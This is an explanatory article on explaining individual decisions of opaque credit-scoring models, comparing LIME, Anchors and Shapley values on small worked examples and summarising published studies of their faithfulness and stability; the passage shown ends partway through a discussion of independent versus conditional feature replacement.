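# Explaining individual decisions of opaque machine learning models, and whether explanations hold up as models grow more complex

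## What makes a model opaque, and what is an explanation of its decision?

When a loan officer refuses a loan, the applicant can ask the officer why. Lenders now leave much of this work to statistical models, which estimate from a credit record how likely an applicant is to default. Some of these models are so large that even their builders cannot trace why one applicant passed and another failed. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain such decisions. Its methods are also used in medicine and criminal justice, but lending is a convenient running example because the inputs have ordinary names and lenders in the United States and many other places must give reasons for a refusal.

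### From a credit record to a refusal

A model's inputs are called its features. In consumer lending, they include credit utilisation (the share of available credit that a borrower is using), the length of the credit history, past delinquencies (late or missed payments) and inquiries (lenders' requests to see the borrower's credit file). Inquiries accumulate when someone makes many applications for credit.

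*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how a bank reaches a credit decision. The bank gathers the records of past customers, notes which of them defaulted within a set period, such as a year, and fits a model that estimates the probability of default from a set of features. It then refuses applicants whose probability is above a chosen threshold and lends to the rest. In practice the process is often messier, and a person guided by the model may make the final decision.

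Many such models calculate in log-odds instead of probabilities. If *p* is the probability of default, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example in which learning about an applicant's card balances raises the estimated chance of default from 10 to 20 percent. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the log-odds rise by log 2.25, or 0.81. Changes in log-odds can be added together, whereas probabilities soon reach the limits of 0 and 1. A log-odds score of zero means an even chance of default, and higher scores mean higher risk, the reverse of the credit scores that consumers see.

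### Four kinds of model

The conventional tool is the logistic scorecard. Its builder sorts each feature into bands and gives each band a value based on how common it is among past defaulters compared with everyone else. Logistic regression then finds a multiplier for each feature, and the applicant's score is the sum of the resulting points. A scorecard is easy to read because the points for one feature don't depend on the others. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, utilisation of 85 percent gets the same value in a fifteen-year file without delinquencies as in a two-year file with recent past-due accounts. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reported that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, used logistic regression and gave readability as a reason.

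A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has a recent delinquency and, if so, whether their credit utilisation is above 60 percent. Each applicant follows one path down to a leaf, which holds the prediction. To understand one refusal, a reader needs only the questions along that path, which can stay fairly short even when the whole tree is enormous. A very deep tree loses this advantage because its paths can be long.

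Gradient boosting builds a long series of trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Anyone can read one tree, but the number of trees makes the whole model hard to follow. The most accurate wine-quality model found in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) had 269 rounds of boosting with trees up to eight questions deep, so a single prediction could rest on some 2,000 answers. The effect of one answer can also depend on the others, as when boosted trees give credit utilisation more or less weight depending on payment history and the age of the file.

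A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. No single weight corresponds to the effect of one feature, and the intermediate values have no names, so a person could check every step of the arithmetic and still not know why the network gave its answer.

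In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well ordinary people can follow such models. They recruited 1,000 participants online and analysed the 930 who passed a basic addition check and said they had made a full effort. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network by hand, then predicted how a small change to one input would affect the output.

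| Model | Right on the original input | Right after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

The network's 54 percent is statistically no better than the 50 percent that guessing would have given. Some of the gap between the models may come from presentation, since the tree appeared as a diagram and the other two as arithmetic worksheets. Nearly a quarter of the participants still got the tree wrong, even though these were toy models with between two and five features.

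Readability is therefore a matter of degree, and a model's type does not guarantee it. Lipton argued that a linear model with a huge number of features, or a deep enough tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Models can also be readable in different ways. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) class decision trees as readable because a person can work through one from start to finish, and logistic regression as readable because each of its parts has its own meaning. They found no objective way to compare readability across such different models, so they used structural proxies such as tree size.

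### Opacity, secrecy and three kinds of complexity

A model is opaque, or a black box, when only a few insiders, or nobody at all, can tell from its structure why it produced a given output. *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as credit scoring and spam filters, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) likewise uses "black box" for both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and proprietary ones.

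If a lender keeps a ten-line scorecard secret, the lender understands it but the applicant can't see it, and publishing it would solve the problem. Publishing all 269 trees of a boosted model would help the applicant very little. Explanation methods aim mainly at opacity that remains after publication. Many of them are *model-agnostic*, a term that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) uses for methods that work without examining the model's internals. They feed in cases and look at the scores that come back. An outsider could also use such a method on a secret scorecard if the owner allowed the queries.

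According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), using machine learning in consumer lending can add technical complexity and call for new ways of validating models. "Complexity" can mean at least three things here.

One source of opacity is the number of features a model uses. Molnar and colleagues count a feature as used if replacing its value with one from another case changes any prediction. Another is the size of the model's structure, such as the number of trees, their depth or the number of weights in a network. The last is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, high credit utilisation might matter a great deal in a two-year-old credit file and hardly at all in a twenty-year-old one.

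To measure interaction, Molnar and colleagues build an approximation of the model in which every feature contributes separately and the contributions add up. They then ask how much of the variation in the model's own predictions this additive version misses:

interaction strength = Σ (model − additive version)² / Σ (model − average prediction)²

Zero means that the features do not interact at all, and 0.25 means that the additive version misses a quarter of the variation.

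Their results show that a model can be complex in one of the three senses and simple in another. On data about superconducting materials, a tree only two questions deep, using 3 features, had strong interactions between them, with an interaction strength of 0.22. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many trees, used all 81 features on the same data and scored only slightly higher, at 0.25. On bicycle rental data, a random forest scored just 0.06, so it was nearly additive despite its size. A claim that explanations fail on "complex" models therefore means little unless we know which kind of complexity is meant.

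### One applicant, two models

An applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation, a past delinquency and many inquiries. Explaining how these features affected the score requires a case to compare the applicant with. Nair and colleagues use a *reference profile*, a case that the lender would approve. Here, the profile has none of the four problems and a risk score of −6. The lender refuses any score above 0.

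Write H for short history, U for high utilisation, D for delinquency and Q for many inquiries, each equal to 1 if the problem is present and 0 if it is not. Two small models score the applicant:

- additive model: score = −6 + 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q
- interacting model: score = −6 + 4(H × U) + 3D + 2.5Q

A short history and high utilisation each add 2 in the additive model, whatever else is in the file, but in the interacting model they add 4 if both are present and nothing if only one is.

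| Case | Additive model | Interacting model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference profile | −6 | −6 |
| Short history only | −4 | −6 |
| High utilisation only | −4 | −6 |
| Short history and high utilisation | −2 | −2 |
| The applicant (all four) | 3.5 (refused) | 3.5 (refused) |

The interacting model adapts an example from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). Its additive counterpart, the starting score and the cut-off are invented. The figures were chosen more for easy arithmetic than for realism. If the scores were log-odds, 3.5 would mean a 97 percent chance of default, and −6 would mean about 0.25 percent.

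Both models use four features and fit on one line, so they differ almost only in interaction. If each of the four problems occurred independently in half of all applicants, the usual measure of interaction, from Molnar and colleagues, would be 0 for the additive model and only about 0.15 for the interacting one. Yet the interaction accounts for 4 of the 9.5 points between this applicant and the reference profile. A measure averaged over a whole population can be low even when the interaction contributes heavily to a particular refusal.

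For the additive model, the 9.5 points divide into 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which can be read directly from the formula. Nair and colleagues observe that the division stops being obvious as soon as two features interact, because part of the difference then belongs to both. The second formula doesn't determine how much of the 4 to attribute to the short history and how much to the utilisation.

### What counts as an explanation

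The refused applicant wants a *local* explanation, one that accounts for this decision. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves overall, for example that it tends to rate people with delinquencies as riskier. That can be true without explaining why a particular applicant was refused, especially one with no delinquencies.

Either kind of explanation describes the model, and the world may work differently. In the additive model, high utilisation raises the score by 2, but we cannot tell from the formula whether running up a card balance makes anyone default.

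A readable model, such as a short scorecard, can serve as its own explanation. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. It is usually an approximation, and Billa and colleagues caution that it may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision. That risk is the main argument for using readable models. Human explanations carry the same risk. Lipton notes that people also explain their decisions after the fact, without seeing how their own brains work, and the loan officer in the opening example would have been doing the same.

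An explanation can be wrong about the decision it is supposed to explain. Two standards for judging explanations are easy to confuse: *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing them is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A persuasive but false explanation may be the worst outcome, since it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

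Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations tests only plausibility. Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions does not show that the explanations are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's decisions. It picks sensible-looking words at random when the model is right and punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, although every explanation was made up. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to supposedly readable models, whose readability they regard as a claim that needs proof. They also doubt that any explanation of a complicated model can be perfectly faithful, because an approximation always loses something, and would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

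Definitions of faithfulness vary slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg define it in terms of the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues define it in terms of the model's behaviour on a particular input. An outsider can at least probe that behaviour by changing the input and watching the score, but the reasoning of large models is hidden. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on systems that produce text, notes that researchers have to judge faithfulness through indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

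The two small models illustrate the difference because their formulas are known. Suppose the applicant reads in a notice that a short credit history, by itself, added 2 points to the risk score. This is true under the additive model but false under the interacting one, where a short history adds 4 points if utilisation is high and nothing otherwise. The statement sounds equally reasonable in both cases, and an experienced credit officer who saw only the notice and the score of 3.5 could not tell which model had produced them.

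## How can a simple local model explain one decision?

A lender's model can be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still behave simply among applicants who closely resemble a rejected applicant. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on that possibility. It fits a small, readable model, called a surrogate, to the original model's behaviour around one case and uses the surrogate's weights as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it became one of the most widely used post-hoc methods.

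### From altered copies to a short list of weights

To explain one refusal, a LIME program:

1. makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's file, each with some features changed;
2. runs every copy through the lender's model and records the output;
3. gives each copy a weight, larger for copies closer to the original;
4. picks a handful of features and fits a linear model to the weighted copies;
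5. reports the linear model's weights, one per feature.

LIME is model-agnostic, so the same procedure works for a scorecard and a neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

As a formula, the explanation is the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

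Here *f* is the lender's model and *g* is any candidate from a chosen family of simple models. Each *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a row of ones and zeros showing which original features the copy keeps. The loss L sums the squared differences between the two models' outputs, each weighted by π(z), the copy's closeness to the original.

Closeness falls off as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the *neighbourhood width*. With a small σ, only near-identical copies have much influence.

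The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. In the 2016 paper it is zero for a surrogate with up to K features and infinite for one with more, so K caps the length of the explanation. LIME selects the features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, because trying every possible set of K features would take too long. It then refits their weights by ordinary least squares.

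### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose predictions they could already explain. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words per prediction. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered over 90 percent of the words the models had used. This was good evidence that LIME works on small, readable models, though the test checked only which words LIME found, not the sizes of their weights, and tests on deeper networks came later.

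Other experiments tested whether explanations help people spot a bad model. One classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57 percent. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the original posts (89 percent) but better on the web pages (69 percent). Online workers who compared explanations of the two could generally pick the better one, even though it had scored lower on the original posts.

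The researchers also built a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies, using training photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the same pictures twice.

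Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that if a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no linear surrogate that is faithful to it. They suggested measuring how closely the surrogate matches the model on the copies and showing that figure to the user.

### The refused applicant under LIME

The applicant has four problems (short history, high utilisation, a delinquency and many inquiries), and each copy either keeps a problem or swaps it for the reference profile's value. Let *p* be the share of the total weight on copies that keep a given problem, with each problem treated independently. At *p* = 0.5, all 16 possible copies count equally. At *p* = 0.9, the neighbourhood is narrow because most of the weight is on copies that differ from the applicant in at most one feature. LIME would produce this second weighting by keeping or swapping each problem with equal probability,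 then dividing a copy's weight by nine for every problem swapped.

In the interacting model, a short history adds 4 points only when utilisation is high, which occurs with weight *p*. A short history therefore adds 4*p* points on average, and the fitted line gives it that weight. Utilisation gets 4*p* for the same reason. Delinquency and inquiries don't interact with anything, so they keep their weights of 3 and 2.5.

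| Model and neighbourhood | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting, *p* = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| Interacting, *p* = 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.97 |
| Additive, any *p* | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

R² is the share of the variance in the model's scores across the weighted copies that the surrogate explains. At *p* = 0.5, the interacting model's scores have a variance of about 6.8, and the linear surrogate leaves 1 of that unexplained.

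At that setting, the two models also receive identical weights, and only the R² distinguishes them. An applicant who saw the weights without the R² would not be able to detect the interaction.

Narrowing the neighbourhood changes the order of the reasons. If the lender reported the top two, it would name the delinquency and the inquiries at *p* = 0.5, but the short history and the utilisation at *p* = 0.9. Both lists are correct, but they are based on averages over different sets of copies. As *p* approaches 1, the weight for a short history approaches 4, which is what the applicant would gain by fixing that problem alone. The weight approaches 0 as *p* does, because a short history has no effect on an otherwise clean file.

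The weights also need not add up to the 9.5-point difference between the applicant and the reference profile. At *p* = 0.9 they total 12.7, because the narrow fit counts most of the shared 4 points twice.

In the additive model, the weights never change and the fit is perfect, so with on/off features the choice of neighbourhood matters only where features interact. With continuous features, curvature matters too. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) uses a wavy curve in a single feature to show that a narrow fit follows the local slope while a wide one averages over the bends. The scale of the output also matters, because LIME usually explains a probability. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so features that add up in log-odds interact once the score is converted to a probability.

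### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

LIME's formula does not determine σ, so the software has to supply a value. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the standard program for tables of data. By default, the program sorts each feature's values into four equally filled bins, draws 5,000 copies and sets σ to the square root of 0.75 times the number of features. A copy "keeps" a feature if its value for that feature falls in the same bin as the original's.

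They proved that, with enough copies, the weights converge to values given by a formula. For an additive model, this formula does not depend on the width, and a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero. For a model that multiplies features together, as the interacting model does with history and utilisation, each feature's weight depends on the others.

The same formula gives a *p* of about 0.28 for the default settings with four features. If each of the applicant's problems filled exactly one bin, the interacting model's weights for history and utilisation would be about 1.1 each. A lender who used the defaults would see these two features at the bottom of the list, although together they account for 4 of the 9.5 points.

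Other settings can matter just as much. Garreau and von Luxburg found cases in which changing the width flipped a weight's sign, so a feature that had counted in favour of an outcome now counted against it. In a test on a linear model, moving from four bins to five pushed every weight close to zero, because the explained case now sat in the middle bin of each feature and the bins on either side cancelled out. Binning also means that applicants who share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two nearly identical applicants on either side of a boundary may get quite different ones. In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg advised readers not to put much trust in the exact size of the weights.

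With a wide neighbourhood, the local model can even give weight to features that played no part in the decision. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses one pair of features when a switching feature is negative and a different pair when it is positive. They report that LIME has trouble identifying the pair in use, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. A lender's model might work this way, scoring new borrowers on income and everyone else on repayment history. Some altered copies of a new borrower would fall into the other group, so repayment history could appear in the explanation of a decision that didn't use it.

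### Different answers from run to run

With four on/off features, a program can score all 16 possible copies. With 20 features there are more than a million, so LIME scores a random sample. A second run on the same applicant draws a new sample and can give different weights.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, demonstrated the problem on loan records pooled from several Italian financial institutions. They ran LIME ten times on one customer's prediction from a gradient-boosted model with 20 features. The runs agreed when the settings were well chosen, but with a poor choice of width and regression penalty, each run gave a different explanation. To detect this instability, they proposed two indices from 0 to 100. One measures how consistently pairs of runs select the same features, and the other how often the confidence intervals for a feature's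 weight overlap between runs.

They also ran LIME on a version of the model with 100 features, and it gave almost all of them similarly small weights. With so many dimensions, the nearest and farthest copies are almost equally distant from the original, so weighting by closeness no longer picks out a neighbourhood. Complexity in the form of many features can therefore make LIME fail, whether or not the features interact.

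Explanations looked more stable in more recent measurements. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a 200-tree forest's predictions for 120 people in US census data, running LIME five times on each. The order of the features barely changed between runs (a median rank correlation of 0.944, where 1 means identical order), and the top three features typically stayed the same. Although the explanations were repeatable, the median R² was only 0.545, so a typical surrogate missed almost half of the variation in the forest's output near the person.

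Increasing the number of copies reduces the noise, as the theory predicts, but requires more queries. Repeating the run at least shows how large the noise is. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that a modest number of repeats was enough to estimate LIME's stability, although five were slightly too few on one dataset.

Widening the neighbourhood also helps, because more copies then have enough weight to influence the fit, but the line tends to fit worse. Visani and colleagues built OptiLIME to manage this trade-off. The user sets a target for R², such as 0.9, and the program searches for the widest neighbourhood that still meets it. They also recommend dropping the default regression penalty, because the copies' weights in a narrow neighbourhood are so small that the penalty dominates the fit and shrinks every coefficient towards zero.

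Another approach replaces the linear surrogate with a nonlinear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its surrogates fitted more closely than LIME's and varied less across a range of widths, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-shaped network. A nonlinear surrogate could represent the link between history and utilisation, but it loses some of the simplicity of a list of weights.

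### Copies of people who could not exist

LIME's standard sampling changes each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even features that are highly correlated in the lender's data are uncorrelated in the altered copies. One copy might combine a two-month credit history with a delinquency from six years ago. The lender's model will still return a score for this impossible person, even though its training data contained no such cases, and the surrogate is fitted to that score in the same way as to any other.

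A variant called DLIME uses only real training records instead of invented people, and selects them by clustering and nearest neighbours. This removes the randomness, so every run gives the same answer. Visani and colleagues note that the approximation may be poor where training data are sparse. An unusual applicant, whose refusal may be the hardest to understand, is likely to be in such a region.

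### Rules instead of weights

Even a well-fitted list of weights doesn't show which other applicants it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also invented LIME, addressed this in *Anchors* (2018) with a method that produces if-then rules. An *anchor* is a set of conditions taken from the case that almost guarantees the model's decision, whatever the other features are. For a model made of 400 boosted trees and trained on data from the loan website Lending Club, one anchor was a single condition, a FICO credit score of 649 or below, which was enough for the model to predict a bad loan.

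An anchor's *precision* is the share of altered cases satisfying the rule that receive the same decision as the original. Its *coverage* is the share of all altered cases that satisfy the rule. The search begins with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and estimates precision by querying the model. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach the required precision with high confidence. The researchers set the required precision at 95 percent.

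Suppose each of the four problems occurs independently in half of all altered cases. The interacting model refuses anyone with a short history, high utilisation and at least one of the other two problems. The rule "short history and high utilisation" has a precision of 75 percent, because a quarter of the people it covers have neither of the other two problems. Adding the delinquency to the rule raises precision to 100 percent but cuts coverage from 25 to 12.5 percent.

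The additive model refuses anyone with at least three of the four problems, so any three make a valid anchor. In the interacting model, however, the rule "short history, delinquency and many inquiries" has a precision of only 50 percent. Anchors can therefore reveal an interaction that LIME's weights did not show at *p* = 0.5. A single anchor may not reveal it, because some anchors, such as "short history, high utilisation and a delinquency", are valid for both models.

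Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what a model would do with new cases and to answer only when confident. After seeing one anchor on census income data, the students answered 43 percent of the time and were always right, while after one LIME explanation they answered 89 percent of the time and were right in 68 percent of those cases. But on data about released prisoners, both groups were about 98 percent accurate after one explanation, and after a second explanation on the income data, the LIME group was slightly more accurate.

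For tabular data, the Anchors program fixes the conditions in the rule and copies all the remaining values from one real record. This preserves the correlations among those values, though they may still be inconsistent with the fixed conditions.

The method has trouble near the boundary between two decisions, where almost any change to the case flips the outcome. The income model gave one person a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that case needed nine conditions and applied to hardly anyone else. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also notes that Anchors has to cut continuous features into bands and that checking a rule's precision can take a great many queries. An anchor also gives no amounts, so the applicant would learn that three problems together were enough for a refusal, but not how much each one added to the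 score.

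## How do Shapley values divide a decision among its inputs?

Unlike LIME's weights, Shapley values always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference profile's. The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In an explanation, features replace people, and the amount to divide is the gap in scores, which is 9.5 points for the refused applicant.

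### Averaging over every order

A Shapley calculation starts from the reference profile and switches its features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. The changes add up to 9.5 points in any order, but in the interacting model the size of a change can depend on which features were already switched. For example, a short history adds 4 points if it is switched after high utilisation and nothing if it is switched before. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders.

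Four features have 24 possible orders. History comes before utilisation in 12 of them and after it in the other 12, so its Shapley value is half of 4, or 2. Utilisation's value is also 2, for the same reason. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5 in every order, so those are their Shapley values.

The usual formula groups the orders by which features come before feature *i*:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

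M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With four features, this share is 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three other features, and 1/12 otherwise. Adding history to S changes the score only when S includes utilisation. Four sets include it, and their shares of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4 add up to one half.

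### The conditions behind the formula

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions, which Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, state as follows:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- *Symmetry*: two features that always move the score by the same amount get equal shares.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never moves the score gets zero.
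- *Linearity*: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Linearity is useful for boosted trees, because a program can explain each tree separately and add up the results.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP, a family of explanation methods, on this formula. They stressed another condition, *consistency*. If a model changes so that a feature moves the output at least as much as before in every context, that feature's share must not fall.

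An older method for trees breaks this rule, as Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. It follows a case down the tree and credits each input tested with the resulting change in the average output. In their example, a tree gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, with an average of 20. The tree tests for fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms, the method credits fever with 20 points and cough with 40. A second tree adds 10 points for any cough and tests for cough first. Cough now matters more, but its credit falls from 40 to 25. The Shapley value of cough rises from 30 to 35, because averaging over orders removes the effect of the order of the tree's tests.

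Lundberg and Lee believed that consistency made the symmetry condition redundant, but Van Batenburg (2025) found a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. Without symmetry, a rule could always switch features in alphabetical order. It would still be consistent and add up to the total, but in the interacting model it would give all 4 shared points to utilisation.

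Splitting a joint effect equally seems natural to people. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 online participants the fever-and-cough tree and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

### One explanation for two models

The additive model gives the same Shapley values (2, 2, 3 and 2.5), although the two models would respond differently if the applicant corrected only one problem.

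| Problem | Shapley value in both models | Fall in score if corrected alone, additive | Fall in score if corrected alone, interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Many inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries under both models. In the additive model, correcting these two problems would lower the score the most, but in the interacting model, correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower it more than correcting either named problem.

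The arithmetic is right, but in half of the orders it measures the effect of adding the short history to a file with normal utilisation, which is not the applicant's situation.

Treated as a small model, the explanation starts at −6 and adds each feature's share. For the interacting model, this produces exactly the same terms as the additive model. The explanation therefore gives the correct score for the applicant and the reference profile, but its score is 2 points too high for the 8 of 16 possible files that have only one of the two interacting problems. LIME produced the same four weights at *p* = 0.5, but its R² of 0.85 was a sign that something was missing. A Shapley total gives no such sign because it is always exact.

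Notices could well depend on such rankings. Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposal to choose the reasons in its notices by average Shapley contribution. They find that the method's mathematical properties don't determine every choice the bank has to make.

### Making the sum computable

An exact calculation needs the score for every set of features, and 100 features form about 10³⁰ sets. SHAP software avoids scoring every set in two main ways.

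*Kernel SHAP* works with any model. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the solution to a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, with no penalty for complexity and with these weights for each altered copy:

weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

Here *k* is the number of features that keep the applicant's values, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of M. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of the applicant's values has weight 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has weight 1/8. The weight is infinite at *k* = 0 and *k* = 4, which forces the surrogate to match the model's outputs for the reference profile and the applicant exactly. This is why the shares add up.

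LIME gives copies less weight the further they are from the applicant, whereas Kernel SHAP gives copies close to the reference profile as much weight as copies close to the applicant. A Shapley value therefore describes the model's behavior across the whole range between the applicant and the reference profile, which makes it less local than it may sound.

When a model has many features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of copies. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees with 10 and 100 features, it used fewer queries to the model than earlier sampling methods and produced more accurate estimates. The estimates still vary from run to run, as LIME's do.

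*TreeSHAP*, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, gives exact answers for trees and sums of trees. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains how the version with a fixed reference case works. An altered copy reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the path there. Where the applicant and the reference case give the same result on a condition, it doesn't matter which of them supplies the feature, so the program only has to check which of the remaining features must come from the applicant and which from the reference. Each leaf follows an all-or-nothing rule whose Shapley values have a short formula, and the program adds these values up over all leaves.

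For a model with M features and T trees, each with up to L leaves and a depth of D, the 2018 algorithm cuts the running time from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to T × L × D². Each explanation took 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimated that sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain its kidney disease data with little noise. Shapley values can therefore be computed even for large boosted models, although for models in general the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected.

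### What does it mean to remove a feature?

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so they need a substitute value. In the worked example, that value comes from the reference profile. Many SHAP programs instead average over a population, and there are two main ways to do that.

*Independent replacement* draws the missing values from the whole population, whatever the applicant's other values are. *Conditional replacement* draws them only from people who match the applicant on the inputs already set to the applicant's values. For an applicant with a very new credit file, independent replacement might fill in a delinquency from years before the file began, while conditional replacement would use only dates found in equally new files. Researchers often call the independent version interventional and the conditional version observational.

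If features are independent, the two give the same answer. If they are correlated, the answers can differ sharply, as an example adapted from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows. Suppose the lender also records whether an applicant has recently opened new accounts, but the additive model ignores this. Each problem occurs in half of the population, independently of the others, except that new accounts and many inquiries always occur together. Compared with the population average, the refused applicant's shares are:

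| Replacement | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | New accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Under conditional replacement, knowing the new accounts also reveals the inquiries, so the two features split the credit. Inquiries drop from second place to a tie for last with a feature that the model never uses.

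Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent replacement is the right choice, because an explanation should describe how the inputs affect the program's output, and the new accounts have no effect on it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional replacement also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it relies on a feature it ignores. They also point out that if nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, any single value identifies that person, and conditional replacement gives every feature the same share.

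*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, argues that conditional replacement is still useful because it can reveal when permitted features act as proxies for one that the model's builders deliberately left out. The paper recommends choosing a method based on whether the explanation should describe the model or relationships in the data.

They tested this on loans from LendingClub, using a logistic regression to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, in that order, to the population average. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the independent ranking than with the conditional one. This was practically guaranteed, because in a linear model the independent Shapley value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average. In a second test, they simulated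 drug responses that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and they found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that independent replacement, like LIME's standard sampling, relies on the model's output for unlikely or impossible cases.

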